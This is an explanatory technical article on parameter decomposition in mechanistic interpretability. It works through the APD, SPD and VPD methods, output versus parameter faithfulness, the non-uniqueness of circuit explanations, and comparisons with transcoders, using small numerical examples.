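# Parameter Faithfulness in Decompositions of Neural Networks

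## What it means to decompose a network's weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. A neural network calculates its outputs using many numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Parameter decomposition splits these numbers into parts, in the hope that each part does one identifiable piece of the calculation, called a mechanism. The parts should add up to the network's actual weights, which is a stricter requirement than reproducing its outputs. Overlapping teams at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, have published the three main methods since January 2025. All three use the same few ideas from linear algebra.

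### Weight matrices, parameter space and rank

While a network processes an input, it holds its intermediate results as lists of numbers called activations. A typical step multiplies one such list, the vector $x$, by a table of weights, the weight matrix $W$, to produce a new list $y = Wx$. Between these multiplications, the network applies fixed nonlinear operations such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers of six weight matrices each. Some of these matrices turn 768 activations into 3,072, and the 24 together hold about 28 million weights.

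One can also write all the weights of a network as a single long list, row after row and matrix after matrix, called the parameter vector. It is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for mechanisms in that space because gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by many small corrections, operates on this vector. The full parameter vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so a mechanism ought to lie somewhere between them. A parameter component is a vector in the same space proposed as one mechanism, and it may have nonzero entries in several matrices. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues contend that even if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across neurons in several layers, a single vector in parameter space would still correspond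 to that fact.

Whole parameter vectors are unwieldy, and the later methods build on something smaller, the rank-one matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix, however large, can output only multiples of one fixed vector. Every such matrix is the outer product $UV^\top$ of two vectors, so that the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ equals $U_i$ times $V_j$. With $U = (3, 1)$ and $V = (1, 2)$ this gives

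$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $A$ by an input $x$ can be done in two steps. The dot product of $V$ and $x$ gives one number, which measures how far the input points along $V$, and multiplying $U$ by that number gives the output. For $x = (2, 1)$, the dot product is $1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 4$, and the output is $4 \cdot (3, 1) = (12, 4)$. For $x = (2, -1)$, the dot product is zero, so the output is too. Researchers therefore call $V$ the read vector and $U$ the write vector.

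Now take a matrix $B$ with write vector $(0, 1)$ and read vector $(1, 0)$, and add it to $A$:

$$W = A + B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum has rank two, and $A$ and $B$ are its subcomponents, meaning rank-one matrices that add up to one weight matrix. On the input $(2, -1)$, $W$ outputs $(0, 2)$, all of it from $B$. On $(0, 1)$, it outputs $(6, 2)$, all of it from $A$. Parameter decomposition exploits the fact that different inputs can depend on different parts of the same matrix. However, $A$ and $B$ are only one of infinitely many ways to split $W$. For example, one could instead split it into two matrices that each keep one column of $W$ and have zeros in the other. All these splits have the same sum, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than the sum.

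A decomposition may also use more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. Braun and colleagues work with a toy model of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. The model is a tiny network that compresses five inputs, few of them active at any time, into two hidden activations and is trained to reconstruct the inputs. Its 2 by 5 matrix has rank two at most, but its natural parts are five rank-one matrices, one for each column, because a column affects the result only when its own input is active. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, the textbook way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot find these five because it returns at most two.

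### Splitting activations and splitting weights

Most work on decomposing neural networks has started from their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given direction. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output activations from its input activations, also using a large set of units of which only a few are active at once. Both methods fit new functions to data that the network has produced. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to studying a program through its runtime variables without reading its source code.

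Bushnaq and colleagues do not dispute that these methods have taught the field a good deal about what networks represent, but they object that the fitted functions have a different form from the original network. This makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. Someone who wants to change one behaviour then does not know which weights to edit, and it is hard to predict what the network will do on data unlike the data studied. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts, so each part can be subtracted from the network.

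The distinction between the two approaches is not sharp. Braun and colleagues grant that a transcoder can be seen as decomposing the transformation a layer performs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, go further and derive the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, with a read vector, a write vector and a gate for each unit. But an ordinary transcoder is trained only to produce the right activations, so the sum of its units need not match the layer's actual weights.

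### What a good decomposition should achieve

Braun and colleagues derive three aims from the minimum description length principle, the principle that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Faithfulness means that the components sum to the parameters of the original network. Minimality means that as few components as possible are needed to replicate the network's behaviour on any given input. Simplicity means that each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, so in practice it spans few layers and has low rank.

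No single aim is enough. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate, but it is longer than necessary, and single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and as minimal as possible, but the component is not simple. The aims also conflict, so the methods turn each into a penalty and minimise a weighted sum. The 2026 work adds another aim, mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns what happens when one removes the parts that an input does not need.

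Decomposing a network's weights relies on the assumption that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. If it did, there would be no separable parts to find. Bushnaq and colleagues take this modularity for granted, and they concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

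### Ablation, masks and causal importance

To find out whether an input needs a part, one removes the part and looks at the output. This is ablation, and it can be partial: one multiplies the part by a number between 0 and 1, its mask, before adding it back to the others. A mask of 1 leaves the part whole and a mask of 0 deletes it. If a matrix consists of subcomponents $U_c V_c^\top$ with masks $m_c$, the network runs with the altered matrix

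$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top.$$

A part can be removable for more than one reason. Its read vector may have a zero dot product with the activations, as with $A$ on the input $(2, -1)$. Or a later step may discard what the part writes, for instance because a ReLU sets the affected number to zero anyway. Removing a part may change the matrix's output, as long as the network's final output stays the same.

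Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turn removability into a number. The causal importance $g$ of a subcomponent on a given input runs from 0, where one can ablate it by any amount without harm, to 1, where one cannot ablate it at all. It fixes the range of masks that the subcomponent must tolerate:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

The number $r$ is free, and each value of it picks one mask from the permitted range.

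- With $g = 0$ the formula reduces to $m = r$, so the mask can be anything from 0 to 1.
- With $g = 0.5$ it becomes $m = 0.5 + 0.5r$. Setting $r$ to 0, 0.4 and 1 gives masks of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, so up to half of the subcomponent may go.
- With $g = 1$ the second term vanishes and $m = 1$ whatever $r$ is.

In the small example, suppose the output of $W$ is the network's output. For the input $(2, -1)$, $A$ should have $g = 0$, because the output is $(0, 2)$ however $A$ is masked. For the input $(2, 1)$, the unmasked output is $(12, 6)$ and halving $A$ would change it to $(6, 4)$, so $A$ should have $g = 1$.

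The requirement is that the network give nearly its original output under every combination of permitted masks on the subcomponents. Deleting all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would be too easy a test. Suppose that on some input one part adds 5 to an output and another part subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it. Testing every combination therefore makes both parts count as important, which Bushnaq and colleagues want because the network uses both.

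Nobody can measure $g$ directly, because there are infinitely many combinations of masks. Instead, an auxiliary network learns to predict it while the subcomponents are being trained. If the predicted $g$ is too low, some permitted masks degrade the output, and the resulting error pushes $g$ up. The auxiliary network could avoid this error by predicting 1 for everything, so a penalty on large values pushes $g$ down. A reported causal importance is therefore an estimate, and a value of 0 is only as reliable as the search for masks that might disprove it.

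A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Two standard measures of how much the masks damage the model are cross-entropy loss and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. KL divergence compares the probabilities given by two models. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the original network gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the ablated network gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence of the original from the ablated network is about 0.51.

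### Three methods

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, splits a network's parameters into components, each a vector as long as the network's full parameter vector. To decide which components an input uses, it estimates from gradients how strongly the output depends on each one and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a number fixed in advance. It then trains the sum of those components to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues tried APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The largest computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons and has about 100,000 weights in the matrices they decomposed. They gave the one-layer version 130 components, so the decomposition needed 130 times as much memory as the original weights. The results also depended heavily on how many components were kept, and nobody would know the right number beforehand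 for a realistic network.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which takes far less memory. It replaced the gradient estimates with causal importance. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts the causal importance $g$ from a single number, the dot product of the read vector with the incoming activations. Training then draws each subcomponent's mask at random between $g$ and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on APD's toy networks and on somewhat harder ones, up to a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons. Because each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices appears only after someone groups the subcomponents that belong together. In the toy networks the right grouping was obvious.

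Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from April 2026, keeps the rank-one subcomponents and the random masks, and adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do the most damage. It also replaces SPD's many tiny predictors with one large network, which takes the activations entering every matrix and predicts all the causal importances at each position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model of 67 million parameters. They excluded the matrices that translate between tokens and activations, leaving the 28 million weights in the 24 matrices described above. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, 9,972 ended up alive (with a mean causal importance above one in a million), and an average position in a text used 205. Going by the reported dimensions, the predictor's main layers alone contain about 400 million weights, far more than the language model itself. The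 subcomponents do not sum exactly to the original matrices, so VPD keeps the difference as a residual component with its causal importance fixed at zero.

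## Matching a network's outputs and matching its parameters

Researchers usually test an explanation of part of a neural network by running only the parts included in the explanation and checking how closely the output matches that of the whole network. APD, SPD and VPD also require a decomposition to match the network's weights, which it can fail to do even if it reproduces every output.

### Faithfulness to outputs

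Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the version of the output test that Braun and colleagues contrast with their own requirement. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and stop just before the recipient of a gift. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections, containing 26 heads.

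To see what the circuit could do alone, they knocked out the heads outside it, replacing each one's output with its average over sentences of the same form that name three unrelated people. Their score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many such sentences. (A logit is the raw score a language model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.) If $F(M)$ is the average for the whole model and $F(C)$ the average for the circuit, then the smaller $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is, the more faithful the circuit. The whole model scored 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

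More generally, a decomposition is output-faithful if it reproduces the network's outputs. To test this, researchers have to choose the inputs, the measure and how to remove the rest of the network, and these choices can affect the result. Because $F$ is an average, a circuit that does better than the network on some sentences and worse on others can still score as faithful. Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages because later units may rely on a head's usual output as a constant, and setting it to zero would remove that constant. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example, in which a small language model had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving those neurons the values they had on other questions left the preference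 almost unchanged.

A circuit can also score well without containing everything the network uses. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one does. Each circuit is faithful on its own, although the network uses both. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A smaller circuit that left out these backup heads, along with some heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the circuit that includes them.

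Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. Removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and the model should leave the two similar, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$ within the circuit. Random choices of $K$ gave small differences. But when they built $K$ head by head to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire score, which showed that the circuit was missing heads even though it had passed the output test.

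### Faithfulness to parameters

Braun and colleagues distinguish their own faithfulness requirement from this output test in the first footnote of the APD paper. In symbols, with $\theta^*$ for the network's parameter vector and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ for the components, a decomposition is parameter-faithful if

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

If $f(x; \theta)$ is the output on input $x$ of a network with parameters $\theta$, it follows at once that

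$$f\Big(x; \sum_{c} P_c\Big) = f(x; \theta^*).$$

This holds for every $x$, including untested inputs. Parameter faithfulness therefore implies output faithfulness, as long as the sum includes every component. If it omits some, it generally no longer equals $\theta^*$, and the equation guarantees nothing about the output.

Matching a network's outputs does not guarantee matching its parameters, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. A related problem can arise in APD when only the highest-scoring components run, because they may learn to produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained these components to match some of the network's hidden activations.

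Some methods search parameter space for directions that do not have to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which learns its directions by reconstructing gradients for individual inputs.

### One function with many sets of weights

The smallest example needs two networks, each with one input, one hidden ReLU neuron and one output:

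$$A(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x).$$

For $x = 1$ both networks output 6, and for $x = -1$ both output 0. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$, both equal $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. But their parameters differ, since with the input weight first, $A$ is the point $(2, 3)$ in parameter space and $B$ is $(3, 2)$.

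The components $P_1 = (2, 0)$ and $P_2 = (0, 3)$ sum to $(2, 3)$, so they are parameter-faithful to $A$. When run together, they also match $B$'s output on every input. But their sum differs from the parameters of $B$ by $(1, -1)$, so they are output-faithful to $B$ but not parameter-faithful to it.

Any positive input weight $b$ with an output weight of $6/b$ would give the same function. A wider network has one such free scale for every hidden ReLU neuron. Reordering its neurons also preserves the function, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. With the GELU, rescaling does not preserve the function exactly, but reordering still does.

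Some changes to an attention head's matrices also leave its output unchanged. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) shows that, for any invertible matrix $L$, replacing $U$ with $UL$ and $V$ with $VL^{-\top}$ leaves the product $UV^\top$ unchanged. The same change works in a head because it applies one matrix to the activations it reads and a second to what it writes, with only a weighted average over positions in between.

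Someone who cares about what a network computes might well find parameter faithfulness arbitrary, because $P_1$ and $P_2$ count as correct for $A$ and incorrect for $B$ even though both networks go through the same steps. The networks differ only in the units of the hidden activation, which is 2 in one and 3 in the other when $x = 1$. On this objection, the criterion tests how someone happened to write a function down, which has no bearing on how the function works.

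This objection concerns changes that alter the weight matrices. Rescaling inside a single subcomponent does not raise it, because parameter faithfulness depends only on the matrix $UV^\top$, which stays the same if one triples the write vector $U$ and divides the read vector $V$ by three.

The best reason to match the parameters is that parameter decomposition is meant to help people understand and edit one particular network. To remove a part, one subtracts its values from the network's actual weights. Subtracting $P_1$ from $A$ leaves $(0, 3)$, which outputs zero for every input. Subtracting it from $B$ leaves $(1, 2)$, which computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a third of the original function. The same edit therefore affects $A$ and $B$ differently, even though they give the same output for every input, and one can predict its effect only from components on the right scale.

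This demand is easy to meet if one knows the symmetry. Multiplying the input weight of each component by 1.5 and the output weight by two thirds turns $P_1$ and $P_2$ into $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which are parameter-faithful to $B$. The arbitrariness returns when the components sum only approximately to the network's weights. A squared-error loss on the weights is 0.04 for a 10% error in the input weight of $A$ and 0.09 for the same relative error in the input weight of $B$.

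Bushnaq and colleagues also stress that every combination of parameter components is a network with the original architecture. Applying masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ to $P_1$ and $P_2$ gives $3m_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 x)$, which still has one neuron and one ReLU. A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it replaces, so it may compute functions that the layer could not compute with any weights. This is a good reason to prefer parts made from weights over fitted substitutes, but it does not favour $A$ over $B$, because they have the same architecture. The answer to the symmetry objection therefore has to come from editing.

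The evidence on editing is thin and mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues changed which emoticons their model predicts by editing one subcomponent's write vector, and they call the result a proof of concept. Cao and colleagues ran a more systematic test on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They picked a feature of the matrix's output, subtracted the components that affected it most from the frozen weights, and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. They divided this by the same measurement for randomly chosen components, so a ratio of 1 means no better than chance. For edits aimed at a single feature, VPD components had ratios between 0.5 and 0.9, while transcoder units, treated as rank-one pieces of the matrix, had ratios between 2.5 and 4.3.

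Cao and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes the transcoder units to sum to the weights. The ratio fell from 3.0 to 1.6 in GPT-2 small and from 4.3 to 2.2 in Gemma-2-2B, but barely changed in Qwen-3-8B. They trained VPD on single matrices with their own settings, so their results do not refute VPD as Bushnaq and colleagues ran it, on all 24 matrices together. The results show that parts can be useful for editing without summing to the whole matrix. Editing requires the right scale for the part being removed, which is a weaker requirement than parameter faithfulness.

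### How many explanations fit one network

In the example of $A$ and $B$, many networks compute the same function. One can also fix the network and ask how many explanations of it pass the usual tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanistic explanations, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation.

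One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a network of its own, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR without error. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

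They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of a formula would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Such tests are stricter than comparing outputs, but they did not settle which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is implemented.

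As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they began with circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, though only up to four gates. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the count to one.

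Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, so Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its small final layers. These layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these circuits, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

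Yavuz has since tested pretrained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their activations from the first step alone often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. When the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

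These experiments concern neurons that can change an answer, which is a weaker property than reproducing the model's behaviour. Part of the effect was simple disruption, since activations copied from an unrelated question also considerably lowered the model's preference for the right answer. Still, an experimenter who found one of these subsets could easily have mistaken it for the only one.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there is always more than one interpretation, since each depends on a chosen level of detail and a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. But many of the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted contradict each other, even though the level of detail was fixed. They note that any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control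 a network. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest requiring it to account for every state of the network and to give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out.

Parameter faithfulness partly solves this problem because it requires a decomposition to account for every weight. But it doesn't rule out any of the 85 XOR circuits, since each circuit adds up to the full network if the remaining weights count as another part.

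### Testing transcoders under a different protocol

If many computations give the same outputs, a substitute trained to match a network's outputs may learn a different computation from the network's. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for signs of this in transcoders that replace the MLPs of a four-layer language model. The model has four MLPs, each made of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. The study used per-layer transcoders, which each replace one MLP, and cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers.

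In a first comparison they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match the activations at each layer. VPD then gave lower cross-entropy loss for the same number of active parts. The comparison was not quite fair, because VPD trains on the model's final output, so they trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output as well. VPD no longer came out ahead across the board. The new transcoders did well in the setting they had trained for, and Bushnaq and colleagues then changed the setting. They used three protocols:

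- **Error-propagating:** all four MLPs are replaced, and each transcoder reads activations that contain the errors of the earlier ones.
- **Clean-input:** all four MLPs are replaced, but each transcoder reads the activations of the original model.
- **Single-layer:** only one MLP is replaced at a time, and the rest of the model stays as it was.

A transcoder that computed exactly the same function as its MLP would do equally well under all three. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with a predicted causal importance above zero and removed the others. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss over the original model for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

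| Replacement | Under its training protocol | Under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input training | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Transcoders, error-propagating training | 0.32 at best | about 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| Transcoders, single-layer training | about 0.13 to 0.19 | about 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |
| VPD, no single training protocol | – | about 0.32 to 0.42 (all three) |

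An increase of 0.18 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1.2, while an increase of 2.9 means it falls by a factor of about 18. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. In their own setting, however, the best transcoders beat VPD. With 16 active units per layer, the clean-input transcoders reached about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

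Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors rather than simply copying the MLPs. This fits the transcoders trained with error propagation, which would keep correcting for errors that are absent from clean inputs. The conclusion is less obvious for the clean-input transcoders, which might have failed only because the errors of earlier transcoders made their inputs unfamiliar. But the single-layer transcoders had also trained only on clean inputs, and their loss rose by less than 1 when all four ran together. This suggests that training the four jointly did make them depend on each other.

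The test gives much less evidence about why VPD was stable. With all its parts in place, a parameter-faithful decomposition would score zero under every protocol, because it would be the original model. But most of the parts were missing in this test, and a correct sum does not determine how the model behaves without them. Bushnaq and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that VPD's training masks random selections of subcomponents in random subsets of the matrices, which creates conditions much like those in all three protocols. The other, which they regard as more fundamental, is that the subcomponents sum to the original matrices and run in the original architecture. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because VPD differs from the transcoders in both respects.

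They also describe VPD's higher loss in the matched settings as an expected consequence of faithfulness, but it could equally mean that VPD removes things the model needs. VPD's loss also falls in the same range under all three protocols, which is odd because replacing one MLP ought to do less damage than replacing four.

All of these results come from VPD's developers and from one small model. Cao and colleagues, an independent group, compared VPD with transcoders in other ways but did not repeat this test. It would be useful to train transcoders on a mixture of the three protocols. If they became as stable as VPD, then VPD's stability would probably come more from varied training than from its use of the original weights.

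## Requiring the parts to sum to the weights

Parameter faithfulness is an exact equation, but APD and SPD only push their parts towards satisfying it. Both treat the sum as one training goal among several and penalise the squared difference between the summed parts and the network's weights. If the decomposed matrices hold $N$ weights in total, APD's faithfulness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,i}\Big)^2.$$

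SPD uses the same loss, written for subcomponents. With $l$ numbering the weight matrices, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j} - \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^l_{c,i}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2.$$

Take the matrix $W = A + B$ from the earlier example, and suppose that training has found $B$ exactly but $A$ at only nine tenths of its true size. The leftover error is

$$E = W - (0.9A + B) = 0.1A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

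and the loss is $(0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.04)/4 = 0.125$.

How strongly this loss pushes the parts to sum to the weights depends on its coefficient relative to those of the other losses. Braun and colleagues mostly set it to 1, and set the coefficient for the penalty on complicated components between 0.7 and 20. But their main text averages the squared errors, while their appendix adds them up. With 100,000 weights, adding them up would make the same coefficient 100,000 times as strong, so we can't tell from the settings how closely the parts had to match the weights.

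### Where the leftover error goes

Both methods leave $E$ out when they test whether a few parts are enough. APD runs the network on the sum of its highest-scoring components. SPD builds each matrix from its masked subcomponents alone, so even with every mask at 1 the network runs on $W - E$. In the example, the input $(0, 1)$ then gives $(5.4, 1.8)$ instead of $(6, 2)$. The input $(2, -1)$ still gives $(0, 2)$, because $E$ maps it to zero.

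Missing weights thus raise the output error only on inputs where they matter. Otherwise, only the faithfulness loss penalizes leaving them out. VPD later changed this by adding $E$ back as an exact residual component.

SPD also has an auxiliary loss that masks one matrix at a time. In Bushnaq and colleagues' formula for this loss, the other matrices keep the network's own weights, but in their pseudocode those matrices are sums of unmasked subcomponents. The two versions are the same only if the leftover error is zero.

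Neither paper reports the final faithfulness loss for its toy networks. The evidence on whether the parts sum to the weights consists of plots, a few remarks in the text, and measurements of how well individual parts match the mechanisms the researchers expected.

### Superposition and shrinkage

The toy model of superposition computes $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where $W$ compresses the inputs and $W^\top$ expands them. Each input is nonzero 5% of the time. Braun and colleagues tried the network described earlier, with 5 inputs and 2 hidden activations, and another with 40 inputs and 10 hidden activations. In both, they expected the mechanisms to be the single-column matrices, which sum to $W$ exactly.

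To compare the learned parts with these columns, they found the part closest in direction to each column. They then calculated two averages across the columns, one of the cosine of the angle between column and part, and one of the ratio of their lengths. Both averages are 1 for a perfect match. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same measures for SPD and added two networks with an identity matrix in the middle.

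| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden, with identity | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden, with identity | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's components were 7% to 11% too short, an error called shrinkage. Braun and colleagues observe that the components still add up to $W$, so the missing piece of each column must be in other components. This fits their guess that each component learned small amounts of the other mechanisms in order to reproduce noise. The noise comes from interference, because five features share two dimensions and each one slightly disturbs the others.

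The guess also involves APD's simplicity penalty. To keep components low-rank, APD penalises their singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition would split them into. The penalty is the sum of these sizes, each raised to a power $p$ of at most 1. Having fewer pieces lowers the penalty, as intended, but so does making the pieces smaller. With $p = 0.9$, shrinking a piece by 10% lowers its penalty by about 9%. The faithfulness loss then pushes the other components to make up the difference.

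SPD needs no such penalty because its subcomponents have rank one from the start. Its sparsity penalty acts on the predicted causal importance $g$, which does not depend directly on the size of $UV^\top$. Causal importance can shrink, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this does little harm because a value of 0.95 still permits a mask of 1. Splitting one important subcomponent into two would not lower the penalty, because both halves would be needed and both would count towards it.

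In the small network, SPD had 20 subcomponents. Five learned the five columns, and the rest shrank to almost zero. The result held across random seeds, whereas APD was so brittle on this network that it needed a change to the way it scores components. The length ratio of 1.031 in the largest identity network is slightly too high, so either the sum is off by about 3% or other subcomponents cancel the excess.

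### An identity matrix in the middle

The identity networks compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I W x + b)$, where $I$ returns its input unchanged. They are used to test a claim about feature splitting, the tendency of sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find finer units as their dictionaries grow. A transcoder trained to imitate $I$ could use one unit per feature, then one for each range of values of a feature, and so on. Braun and colleagues had argued that parameter decomposition cannot split features this way, because with the extra parts the total would no longer equal the weights.

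Arithmetic supports them in the small network, where five features pass through a 2 by 2 identity matrix. With five rank-one parts that each pass on one feature at full strength, an input with one active feature would need one part instead of two. But these parts cannot sum to the identity, because the diagonal entries of each part add up to 1, for a total of 5, while those of the identity add up to 2. If the features form a regular pentagon and each part reads and writes along its own feature, the parts sum to 2.5 times the identity.

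SPD split $I$ into two subcomponents that sum to it, and $W$ into the expected five. In the larger network, it found 10 for $I$ and 40 for $W$. In both networks, the individual subcomponents of $I$ have no meaning on their own, since many other sets have the same sum. But nearly all of them matter on every input, so they belong together as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed on this network. Requiring the parts to sum to the weights would not have been enough for SPD either, because parts that never become active could make up the difference between five full-strength parts and $I$. The random masks discourage this by switching such parts on.

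### More functions than neurons

The compressed-computation network has 100 inputs, each active 1% of the time, and must output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random embedding maps the inputs to 1,000 activations. One matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, feeds these activations to 50 ReLU neurons, and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, writes the neurons' outputs back into the activations. The network spreads each function over several neurons because it has fewer neurons than functions. Braun and colleagues wanted to recover one component per function.

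APD largely succeeded. For each input, the researchers multiplied how strongly it affects each neuron by how strongly that neuron affects the corresponding output. One APD component had nearly the same pattern of products across neurons as the whole network. The researchers also removed half the components at random. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, but a lot if those were removed.

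Some components, however, also held part of a second function, and shrinkage occurred again. This time, much of it came from the number of components APD keeps. On average, one input is active at a time, but Braun and colleagues kept an average of 1.28 components so that APD would rarely have too few. The spare components took over part of some functions. Keeping an average of exactly one component reduced this problem, but more components then combined two whole functions.

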